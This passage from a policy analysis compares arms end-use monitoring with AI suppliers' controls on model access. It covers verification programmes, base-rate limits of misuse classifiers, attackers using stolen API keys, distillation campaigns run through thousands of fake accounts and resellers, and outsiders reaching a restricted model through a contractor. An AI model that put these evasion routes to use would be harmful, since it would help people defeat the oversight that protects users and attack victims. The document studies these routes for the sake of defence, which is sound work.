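The schemes for biology rely more on institutions. OpenAI's trusted access for biology is for organisations, and the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply must be verifiable. The research purpose must also fit the institution's mission, which helps OpenAI judge whether the stated purpose is plausible. For example, a request to work on vaccines is more plausible from a vaccine laboratory than from a marketing agency. However, this check does not establish what an individual scientist will do once access is granted.

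Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants promise that their answers are accurate and that they will report changes. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate scheme that gives selected institutions a less restricted service after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls. Vetted researchers can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

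| Programme | What the supplier checks | What it mostly takes on trust | Does past conduct count at entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern | Names against a watch list; for selected deals, the buyer and sometimes the delivered goods | Use and resale in deals it does not select | Yes, through the watch list |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Identity, or an organisation's intake information | That the work is authorised; organisations' login security | Little in the published criteria |
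| Anthropic Defense Access | Photo ID or business registration | Purpose and some security controls | Little |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | The same, plus accreditation or evidence of work | Background checks, network controls, permission for tests | Partly, through credits or client references |
| OpenAI biology access | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, fit with the institution's mission | Insider controls and incident reporting | Little in the published criteria |

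The AI programmes seem to have nothing like the arms watch list, which makes an applicant's bad record available for later applications and to other agencies. A firm that OpenAI removes for misuse could apply to Anthropic with the same certificates. Suppliers could share the names of customers they have removed, but a mistake by one supplier would then shut an innocent applicant out of all of them.

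### Is the checking worth its costs?

Take again the invented supplier that turned away 100 of 1,000 applicants, 15 of whom were misusers. The other 85 were honest, so it refused nearly six honest firms for each misuser it kept out. Let h be the harm that one excluded misuser would have done, and c the loss to one honest firm that the supplier refuses. Ignoring the cost of the checks themselves, the screening is worthwhile if

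15 × h > 85 × c.

For help with ordinary coding, h is small and this probably fails. For a model that completes 95% of advanced attack requests, h could be hundreds of times c, so even a fairly inaccurate check would be worthwhile. But if 12 of the 15 misusers can get an equally good model elsewhere, the supplier has effectively denied only three, and has turned away about 28 honest firms for each of them.

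This is a reason to require heavy checks only for the most dangerous capabilities. The earlier KYC proposal for firms that rent out computing power would similarly set a usage threshold, so that the checks applied to frontier developers and exempted most customers. Identity checks also make a later ban harder to evade, a benefit the inequality omits.

Checking recipients reduces their privacy. Users of Anthropic's programme hand over identity documents, and by default the company keeps their Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days. A penetration tester's records may describe unrepaired holes in a client's systems, so the archive is worth stealing. Anthropic is building a version that stores the data in infrastructure the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. Until it is ready, eligible organisations that already had an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption.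 Independent researchers are much less likely to have one, so for now small users give up more privacy.

Individuals can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access at all. Young firms may also have trouble, although a CVE credit can get a firm in without the year of business registration that the small-firm route requires. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants in April, eight of which were large American banks or investment firms. OpenAI also gave grants to smaller security companies and looked for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws, so past conduct counted toward funding rather than access.

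A mistaken refusal can be hard to correct. In August 2026 OpenAI offered no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification, and its support staff could neither override a result nor explain it. The company also removed access from some individual members after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised, but those members had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. Losing access for reasons unrelated to their behaviour weakens users' incentive to behave well.

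Researchers in poorer countries probably have the hardest time passing these checks, though outsiders can't easily tell how many are turned away. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory. Someone whose national company register isn't online can upload dated documents instead, but starts at a disadvantage. Industry certificates and hardware security keys cost the same or more where wages are lower. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups including local governments, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This makes the model more affordable but doesn't help applicants prove who they are.

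People who fail the checks or never apply still have the ordinary safeguards, which get in the way of honest work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic reduces this problem a little by giving applicants for a higher tier any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their request. Appeals to a human reviewer would also help, as would accepting references from the maintainers of a software project the applicant has helped to repair. Such a reference is free and is better evidence of good conduct than a passport.

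## Seeing how recipients use what they were given

A good reference describes how an applicant behaved before it had the weapon or the model, so the supplier has to keep monitoring the recipient to learn what it does afterwards. American officials can usually find out where a missile is, but seldom what soldiers have done with a rifle. An AI company can read the requests recipients send, although it has to pick out the harmful ones from an enormous number of ordinary ones.

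### Golden Sentry

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons that the US government transfers to other governments. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring* sets out the rules. Most equipment gets only routine monitoring. At least once a quarter, military staff at the US embassy must observe some American-supplied item or group of items and record the check. They usually do this while visiting a base for another reason.

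A check on how recipients use equipment can require very little. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit covering El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, found that staff had completed one check by looking at a social media post that showed an American-supplied aeroplane being loaded with Covid-19 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly at an Independence Day celebration. Even so, the staff in Guatemala and the staff in Honduras each completed a check every quarter in only one of the five fiscal years from 2017 to 2021. A casual look can still reveal a problem. In its 2025 audit, GAO describes an official who noticed markings on some vehicles, which suggested that the recipient had passed them to a unit the United States had not authorised.

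Sensitive items get enhanced monitoring. These include weapons with secret technology or encryption, and ones that a terrorist could easily carry and hide, such as shoulder-fired missiles. US inspectors certify most storage sites before the items arrive. Embassy staff then visit every year to assess security and check every item by serial number. Seals on missile containers show whether anyone has opened them. The recipient must also report any missile it fires, so staff can tell a used missile from a missing one.

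The count depends on an accurate list of the items that need enhanced monitoring. In all three Central American countries, embassy staff had drawn up an inaccurate one, and nobody noticed for years. Also, when DSCA sends its own inspectors, the recipient normally hears about the visit months ahead. It could repair a neglected storeroom in that time, but it couldn't easily replace a missing missile with one that has the same serial number.

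American staff may be unable to visit a war zone. DSCA can then let the recipient count the items itself, if a senior US commander explains why this is necessary and the recipient signs a reporting plan. Staff must still record every sensitive item by serial number before it enters the area. The recipient then sends in its own records, such as barcode scans, and the embassy marks the items as "Observed by Partner Nation".

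GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) found that the Pentagon could not directly observe some sensitive items in Ukraine and had let Ukrainian officials report on them, but had not formally assessed whether this worked. Two years later, Pentagon officials were still promising to do so. The starting records were also sometimes wrong, because officials logged weapons as delivered weeks before they reached Ukraine. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024) called for better inventories and for more complete and timely reports of losses. According to The Intercept's *The State Department Isn’t Telling Congress When U.S. Weapons Fall*, later reviews found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks. Barcode scans are better evidence than a general assurance, but the recipient whose honesty is in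 question still supplies them.

### What a count cannot show

US law calls for monitoring that gives reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that recipients use equipment for its intended purpose. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2022 that Golden Sentry checks whether recipients still have the equipment and protect it properly, but does not verify how they use it.

GAO's main example was a fleet of 220 Jeeps, which the United States gave Guatemala between 2013 and 2018 for task forces that fight drug trafficking and other crime in border areas. The Pentagon and the State Department reviewed at least five allegations that Guatemala had misused them, but at first recorded only one. In one case, the Pentagon determined that Guatemala had deployed the Jeeps to intimidate US embassy officials. An inspector could have counted all 220 Jeeps and learned nothing about this. (The Jeeps came under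 a counter-narcotics law that did not require Golden Sentry checks, but officials said their response would have been no different if it had.)

The Pentagon replied that its staff are unlikely to witness misuse because they do not observe military operations. It relies on recipients' assurances and expects to hear about misuse from third parties. It also thought most problems would come from honest misunderstandings about when a recipient needs American approval. The Pentagon called monitoring operational use "not feasible" in a passage that three US senators later quoted, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State*. It cited the volume of weapons, a shortage of staff, lack of access to areas of fighting, and the danger to its personnel.

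American officers can't practically follow every rifle. Following up other people's reports takes much less work, but officials did not always do that either. In 2018 a newspaper reported that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians. Neither department investigated. State Department officials told GAO it was unclear whether the rifles had come from a commercial sale or from the Pentagon, which had also given Honduras rifles of that type.

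GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how recipients use what they were given. The Pentagon agreed, but three years later, in December 2025, officials were still working with the State Department on a study, according to GAO.

### How arms violations come to light

By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 incidents that might have broken a transfer agreement. For 33 of them, the 2025 audit gives a source outside the embassy's ordinary checks:

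| How officials learned of the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The recipient reported it | 15 |
| News or social media | 12 |
| A visit by DSCA inspectors | 4 |
| Intelligence channels | 2 |

Embassy staff presumably reported most of the other 125, since State Department officials told GAO that they heard of violations mainly from them. The recipients' own reports concerned lost items, storage problems and modifications, which an inspector might have found anyway. A recipient has some reason to admit a loss before the annual count, but much less reason to report misusing a weapon.

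The list of 158 incidents is also incomplete. GAO found three more that had been reported directly to the State Department and never added to the Pentagon's list. Embassy staff use their own judgement about what to pass on, because the State Department has not told them which incidents to report. Staff in four countries said they might first help the recipient fix a problem such as the wrong lock on a storeroom door. One Pentagon official said that staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices at all, for fear of disrupting relations with the recipient.

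If staff fix a lock without reporting it, no one can tell whether the same recipient keeps making the same mistake, even though a quiet fix may well be the quickest way to make the weapons safer. Reports can also arrive late. The State Department heard about 17 incidents more than a month after DSCA did, and about one incident more than a year after officials first identified it. In 2025 the department agreed to GAO's recommendation to define what staff should report and when, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in April 2026.

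The chance of catching a violator, p in the deterrence formula, may be fairly high when a recipient of American weapons loses a missile that staff count every year. It is probably much lower when a recipient uses an ordinary rifle or vehicle for a forbidden purpose, unless the victims or a journalist can show where it came from.

### Reading the requests

If a customer uses a model through an API, the supplier can in principle examine every request. Suppliers usually start with automated classifiers. Anthropic uses them to analyse users' requests and to evaluate the model's answers before or after delivery. Checking an answer before delivery can stop a dangerous one from reaching the user, while checking afterwards can only alert someone that the user already has it.

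A single message is often weak evidence of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less foreign. One network, which befriends people before defrauding them, approached a stranger on Facebook with a friendly message about golf. Such a message would be harmless in almost any other context, so the supplier has to consider what else the account is doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company focuses more on patterns of behaviour than on single exchanges. Anthropic uses software that summarises large numbers of conversations and then looks for patterns across the summaries.

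According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, human investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where possible, who the user is. They ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the classifiers. Their leads come from automated tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources.

### What the companies have found

Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, described a business that used the company's model, Claude, to run political influence campaigns for several clients. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a larger operation of the same kind. The report traced about 70 fake news sites to one account and linked the account to a French digital advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, though most of those Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers.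 Anthropic therefore caught the operation before it found much of an audience, but well after it began publishing.

AI providers can sometimes read a recipient's own account of how it broke the rules, which an arms inspector rarely could. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that ran fake American and Chinese-immigrant personas and also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to keep the operation secret.

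Other attackers did much more damage before their access ended. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used AI keys stolen from legitimate customers to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took party donor and member records, student applications (some from minors) and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. These periods measure how long the attackers used the keys, so Anthropic may have noticed the activity some time before the access ended.

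A stolen key undermines monitoring because the supplier can see the thief's requests but attributes them to the key's owner, which may be a carefully vetted company with a long record of good behaviour. Even if the supplier spotted every harmful request, p in the deterrence formula would be close to zero for the thief, and the owner could lose access for something it did not do.

Suppliers also depend on outsiders, much as the Pentagon does. A Russian-speaking Anthropic user in the Central African Republic produced material for a radio station there, under standing instructions to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. Most of it looked like an ordinary local journalist's work. Anthropic began investigating only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that researches Russian operations abroad. By then the station was broadcasting the material every day and local news outlets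 were carrying it. Anthropic could have read every script beforehand, but it did not know who was behind them.

It is hard to tell from these reports how much misuse the companies catch. They choose which cases to publish, and they can't publish the ones they never noticed. Anthropic says it selected its most notable cases, which aren't typical of misuse. It also found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may also have found the weaker models good enough, or have misused the stronger ones without Anthropic noticing.

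### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service has one million accounts and 100 of them are abusive. Its monitoring flags 90% of the abusive accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones. That gives 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are abusive.

In general, if b is the share of accounts that are abusive, p the chance of flagging an abusive account and f the chance of flagging an innocent one, then

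share of flags that are correct = b × p / (b × p + (1 − b) × f).

The result depends heavily on b and f. The last two rows of the table use the hypothetical supplier from earlier, which admitted 900 vetted firms, including 5 that would misuse the model.

| Illustrative case (p = 0.9) | Abusive accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 accounts, 100 abusive, f = 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
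| The same, with f = 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 900 vetted firms, 5 abusive, f = 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.9 | 83% |
| The same, with f = 20% | 4.5 | 179 | 2% |

With only 900 customers and f at 0.1%, the supplier could investigate every flag thoroughly, which is a good reason to screen customers, even imperfectly. But the fourth row may be more realistic for security firms. Honest penetration testers routinely break into systems, so a classifier that looks for break-ins will flag many honest firms, and the supplier won't be able to tell from the requests alone which firms had permission.

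Even 0.1% is a demanding target. If an ordinary account makes 1,000 requests a month and any one flag marks the whole account, the classifier can make only about one mistake per million innocent requests. (This assumes that the mistakes are independent. In practice they probably cluster on people with unusual jobs, such as toxicologists and crime novelists.)

In the first row, automatically banning every flagged account would remove 90 abusive customers but shut out about 1,000 honest ones. This would hardly weaken deterrence, because a guilty user would face a 90% chance of a ban and an innocent one a 0.1% chance, so good behaviour would still be far safer. To avoid banning so many honest customers, the supplier needs people to review the flags. At two hours per flag, the review would take about 2,200 hours. If that many flags came in every month, the supplier would need around fourteen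 full-time investigators.

Review can also be too slow to protect the victim. Anthropic describes one attack that went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation the next day might protect the next victim, but not this one. To prevent the first attack, the supplier has to block the dangerous request automatically. It can accept more mistaken blocks than mistaken bans, because one refusal harms an honest user much less than losing an account.

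### Where visibility ends

The supplier can monitor only the traffic that reaches it in readable form, and some customers have good reasons to limit what it sees or keeps. A hospital or law firm, for example, may insist on zero data retention. The supplier can still run a classifier on each request as it passes through, but it can't compare today's request with last month's, and an investigator who receives a tip will have no past requests to examine. The supplier could instead keep only flagged requests, or monitor records that the customer stores, as Anthropic plans to do.

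If a customer reaches the model through another company's cloud, that company may hold the customer's identity, payment details and logs. The cloud company and the model's developer might together have enough information to recognise misuse, but only if their contract lets them combine it.

A model on a customer's own premises or on a classified network can be even harder to monitor. The developer's staff may have no connection to the computers and no permission to read what passes through them. The developer then has to rely on the customer's reports, as the Pentagon sometimes did in Ukraine, but without serial numbers to check them against. It might learn how many requests the customer made, but little about what they were for. Outsiders matter more in these cases, and Microsoft has already learned from a newspaper that a government customer was misusing its services.

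Some harmful projects also consist mostly of harmless-looking parts. A fraud may need a website, a translation and a spreadsheet, and each request could equally come from a small business. A supplier has a reasonable chance of recognising the project if it sees all of it in one account, but a much smaller chance if it sees only a fragment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers seldom use only one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. Suppliers can share what they find, as Anthropic sometimes does with industry partners. But to catch every such project, they would have to pool far more data about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

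The supplier usually can't see what happens to an answer after the user receives it. Anthropic says it often sees an influence operation while someone is still building it, but loses sight of it once it goes live. It then relies on public reporting, outside research and data from other platforms to learn whether anyone read the operation's articles. Similarly, a supplier may see a model write a program but never learn where the user runs it.

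The supplier sees more when the model works as an agent, running commands itself and reading the results before deciding what to do next, because those results pass through the supplier's service. Most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's 2026 report worked this way, which is probably one reason the company could describe in such detail what the attackers stole. When someone asks for a piece of code and runs it elsewhere, the supplier has much less evidence of how it was used.

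## How weapons and model access reach people who were not approved

A supplier can watch its approved customers closely and still not know who ends up with its weapons or model access. A rifle can change hands several times after the last inspection, and many people can share one login. Diversion usually goes unnoticed until someone finds the weapon or recognises that the traffic comes from an unapproved user, so nobody knows how common it is.

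### How weapons go astray

Often a genuine buyer passes the weapons on. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, identifies these buyers by recording the serial or batch numbers on captured items and asking the manufacturer and the exporting government who bought them. In *Weapon Supplies into South Sudan's Civil War* (2018), it reported that EU countries had sold arms and ammunition to Uganda, which had passed some of them to South Sudan's government. The EU had an embargo on South Sudan at the time, and Uganda had promised the sellers that it would keep the goods.

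Retransfer can also be very quick. *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017), by the same organisation, traces an anti-tank missile that an EU manufacturer sold to the United States. Within two months of leaving the factory, the missile had passed to a party in the Syrian war and then to Islamic State fighters in Iraq, so an annual inspection would have come too late.

In a more recent case, fighters in Darfur, Sudan, stopped a convoy in November 2024 that was supplying the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army, and found Bulgarian mortar rounds in it. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Bulgaria had told UN investigators it had exported matching rounds to the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and had never approved a re-export. The Emirates denies arming the group. Markings on the rounds identify the last lawful buyer, but not who moved them afterwards. The UN human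 rights office's *Impact of arms transfers on human rights* (2025) notes that states and private actors have kept sending arms to the warring parties in Sudan and South Sudan despite the risk of serious abuses.

Traffickers sometimes get approval for a fictitious buyer by forging an end-use certificate or setting up a front company. Even genuine resellers are a problem, because the exporter has approved the shop and knows nothing about its customers. Thieves and corrupt guards take weapons from storerooms, and armies lose them in battle. Iraq's prime minister said in 2015 that his country's forces had lost 2,300 Humvees when Islamic State captured Mosul the year before. Better screening of Iraq as a buyer would have prevented that only if it had led the exporter to refuse Iraq the vehicles.

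### What the neighbours import

Traced weapons are weak evidence of how common diversion is, because investigators reach only some battlefields. Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, looked for signs of diversion in trade figures. If suppliers evade an embargo by sending weapons through neighbouring countries, those countries' recorded imports should rise.

Neighbours of a country at war may buy more weapons with or without an embargo, so comparing their imports before and after one could mislead. Using data on 164 countries from 1960 to 2018, Bove and Böhmelt compared countries whose neighbour was at war and under a mandatory UN or EU embargo with countries whose neighbour was at war but not under one. They allowed for each country's usual level of imports, worldwide changes from year to year, and factors such as national income and whether the importer was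 itself at war.

Countries bordering an embargoed country imported over 70% more weapons than they otherwise would have. In a separate analysis, individual exporters sold less directly to the embargoed country and more to its neighbours. The embargoes therefore seem to have reduced the open trade and shifted some of it to the surrounding region.

This is what diversion would look like, but there are other explanations. An exporter that has lost a customer may look for a new one nearby. Neighbours may also arm because they expect trouble. Bove and Böhmelt found that neighbours were no more likely to get into a war with another state after the embargo, but these countries could still have armed out of fear.

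A better reason to doubt the fear explanation is that evidence of extra imports appeared only where the neighbour's relations with the embargoed country were not hostile, whereas a frightened neighbour should import more when relations are hostile. The effect was also weaker among countries with a higher international standing, which probably have more to lose if caught.

The main data cover items such as aircraft, armoured vehicles and ships, which are hard to move across a border in secret, but a further analysis of small-arms deals supported the same conclusion. A neighbour could also keep the new equipment and pass on its old stock. Bove and Böhmelt did not observe any weapons crossing a border, and they can't say what share of the extra imports did. They suggest using the pattern to choose which countries to investigate, which seems sensible because the 70% is an average and many of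 the neighbours may have done nothing wrong.

An earlier study, *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2010), took a similarly indirect approach, examining arms makers' share prices during events in eight embargoed countries. If a company's shares rise when the fighting there gets worse, investors may expect it to make illegal sales.

### Smuggled chips

AI chips fall between weapons and model access. Smugglers can move them like rifles, but buyers want them for their computing power, which they can also rent remotely. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips to China.

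In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips using false shipping papers. In a related case, prosecutors said that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. A month earlier, prosecutors had charged four people over chip purchases made through Janford Realtor, a Florida firm that allegedly never dealt in property. According to the indictment, 400 older Nvidia chips reached China through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped two further shipments.

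Estimates of total smuggling are very rough. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If a chip costs about $30,000, the Texas scheme involved around 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the central estimate for 2024. The prosecutions prove that smuggling happens but are little help in estimating its scale.

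A smuggled chip, like a diverted missile, works without the seller's help. But a company training a leading model needs thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity, and an operation that size is harder to hide than a crate of rifles. The company will also want newer chips within a few years.

### Copying Claude

A laboratory that is short of chips can save some computing by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In its February 2026 report on the fraudulent Claude accounts, Anthropic warned that distillation lets Chinese companies defeat the purpose of the chip controls. It also argued that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls still help.

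The three laboratories were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges. The laboratories mainly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and such grades can be used to train another model.

The 16 million exchanges were spread over about 24,000 accounts and averaged fewer than 700 per account, which would not look odd for a busy programmer. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and would seem harmless on its own. But Anthropic noticed variations of such prompts arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. The reseller with more than 20,000 accounts made the pattern harder to see by mixing in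 requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

At the Cambridge researchers' American price of 26 cents per text-message check, replacing all 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,000. A check that cost $100 to defeat would raise that to $2.4 million, which a large AI laboratory could still afford. (Both figures leave out payment cards and the fees for using Claude.)

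By the time Anthropic published the February report, it had tightened its checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most, and was sharing technical evidence with other AI companies. The campaigns still grew. In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges.

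| Laboratory | Exchanges in the February 2026 report | Exchanges in the September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
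| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

Some of this growth may reflect better detection. But the bans didn't stop Alibaba. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to another pool, which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### Users who did not know they had Claude

Some of the diverted access reached people who had never asked for it. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests for its own model, Kimi, to Claude and returned Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

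Anthropic assessed that one of these customers was probably linked to the Chinese military. That customer uploaded surveillance data on one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek similarly forwarded requests from someone working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry. Anthropic's regional ban therefore failed to keep Claude from users who had not tried to get round it. Forwarding the requests also exposed those users' data to an American company without their knowledge.

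Other laboratories could obtain Claude's answers without sending it a request. SenseTime's training data included conversations it had bought from third-party vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that log what their users do. Anthropic can close the account of a middleman it identifies, but SenseTime doesn't need an account to buy transcripts. MiniMax set up its own reselling service behind a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic thinks it was meant to harvest the conversations.

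### How strong the accusations are

The Chinese side has mostly disputed the accusations in general terms. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which reported on the June letter for the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry and called the allegations an attempt to hold China back. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment at the time of the report. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later. China's commerce ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

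Critics outside China objected more to the accuser, Anthropic. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes commentators who found the complaint hard to accept from a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Their point about double standards is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese laboratories used fake accounts.

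Anthropic describes several kinds of evidence, including network addresses, payment patterns and request data that matched particular employees, but outsiders can't check most of it. The company also uses these findings to defend chip controls that benefit it. Other sources offer some support. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, and Google has published its own account. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models, including GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic had also named five of the six.

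The advisory is careless in places. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mistake is a reason not to rely too heavily on the advisory's details.

The evidence that the copying happened on a large scale seems strong, but how much the laboratories gained from it is much less clear. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, a model improved considerably with fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected. In those experiments, the improvement could extend to dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, and Claude's safeguards did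 not carry over. But nobody outside Alibaba can compare Qwen with a version trained without Claude's answers.

Tighter restrictions on access appear to have helped. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never offered to the general public. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its employees judged to be weaker. But according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot still extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

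### Outsiders in Mythos Preview

The distillers needed thousands of fake customers, but a few people got into a much more closely guarded model with the help of one contractor.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on how members of a private Discord group got access to Claude Mythos Preview. They began using it on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic and already had some access. The group guessed where the model was with the help of information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI-training start-up. The group used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story about two weeks later.

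Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". That wording suggests it may have heard about the intrusion from the journalists. It had found no evidence that the intrusion affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The investigation was still going on in late April, and VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut them off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic's September report found no malicious hacking with Mythos up to August, which is at least consistent with the account that the intruders were a few curious users.

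Anthropic had hand-picked the members of Project Glasswing, but this route went through one of its own suppliers. Contractors, cloud partners and staff can all become unintended recipients, and checks on customers won't cover them.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". A simple calculation supports the general point. Suppose 5,000 people can reach a model and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then

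1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000 ≈ 39%.

With 500 people it would be about 5%, though the chance per person is invented and leaks may not be independent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have had the model. This doesn't follow from the incident, although a state intelligence service would have had more reason than a Discord group to try to get it and to keep quiet if it succeeded.

### What the supplier can take back

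Closing a diverted account recovers only part of what the supplier has lost.

| What has gone astray | What the supplier can still do | What the holder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A rifle or missile | Refuse further weapons, parts and ammunition | The weapon, for as long as it works |
| An AI chip | Refuse further chips and support | Several years of computing |
| A fraudulent account or stolen key | Close it | The answers already received |
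| Answers used for distillation | Block further collection | The model trained on them |
| Stolen model parameters | Nothing that affects the copy | The whole model |

The supplier's speed of response matters most in the third and fourth rows. At its peak, Alibaba conducted nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it could match the combined total of the three laboratories in the February report in about six days. A supplier that took a month to close the accounts would have stopped further copying but recovered none of the material already copied.

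Distilled models go out of date, however. MiniMax's rush to the new Claude model shows that a copier wants to keep coming back, so closing its accounts can still slow it down. Stolen parameters would age in the same way. A year-old model may be worth little to a competitor trying to keep up, but it could still be very useful to a criminal attacking companies that haven't updated their software.

A supplier can sometimes disable diverted hardware too, as SpaceX did with Starlink terminals, which connect to its satellites. SpaceX does not sell the terminals to Russia, but Russian forces in Ukraine had obtained them. In February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX cut off the others. Ukraine's defence minister said that the terminals in Russian hands had stopped working.

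SpaceX had always been able to switch off a terminal, but it could not reliably tell Russian terminals from Ukrainian ones along the same front line until Ukrainian soldiers and civilians had to register theirs to stay connected. Ukrainian officials soon warned that Russia was responding by pressing the families of prisoners of war to register terminals on its behalf. AI companies face the same difficulty when they ask the holders of suspicious accounts to prove who they are. Anthropic now does this when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. A reseller can pay real people to pass the check or trick them into it, but this costs more than inventing identities and leaves someone the supplier can trace.

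## Whether suppliers cut off those who break the terms

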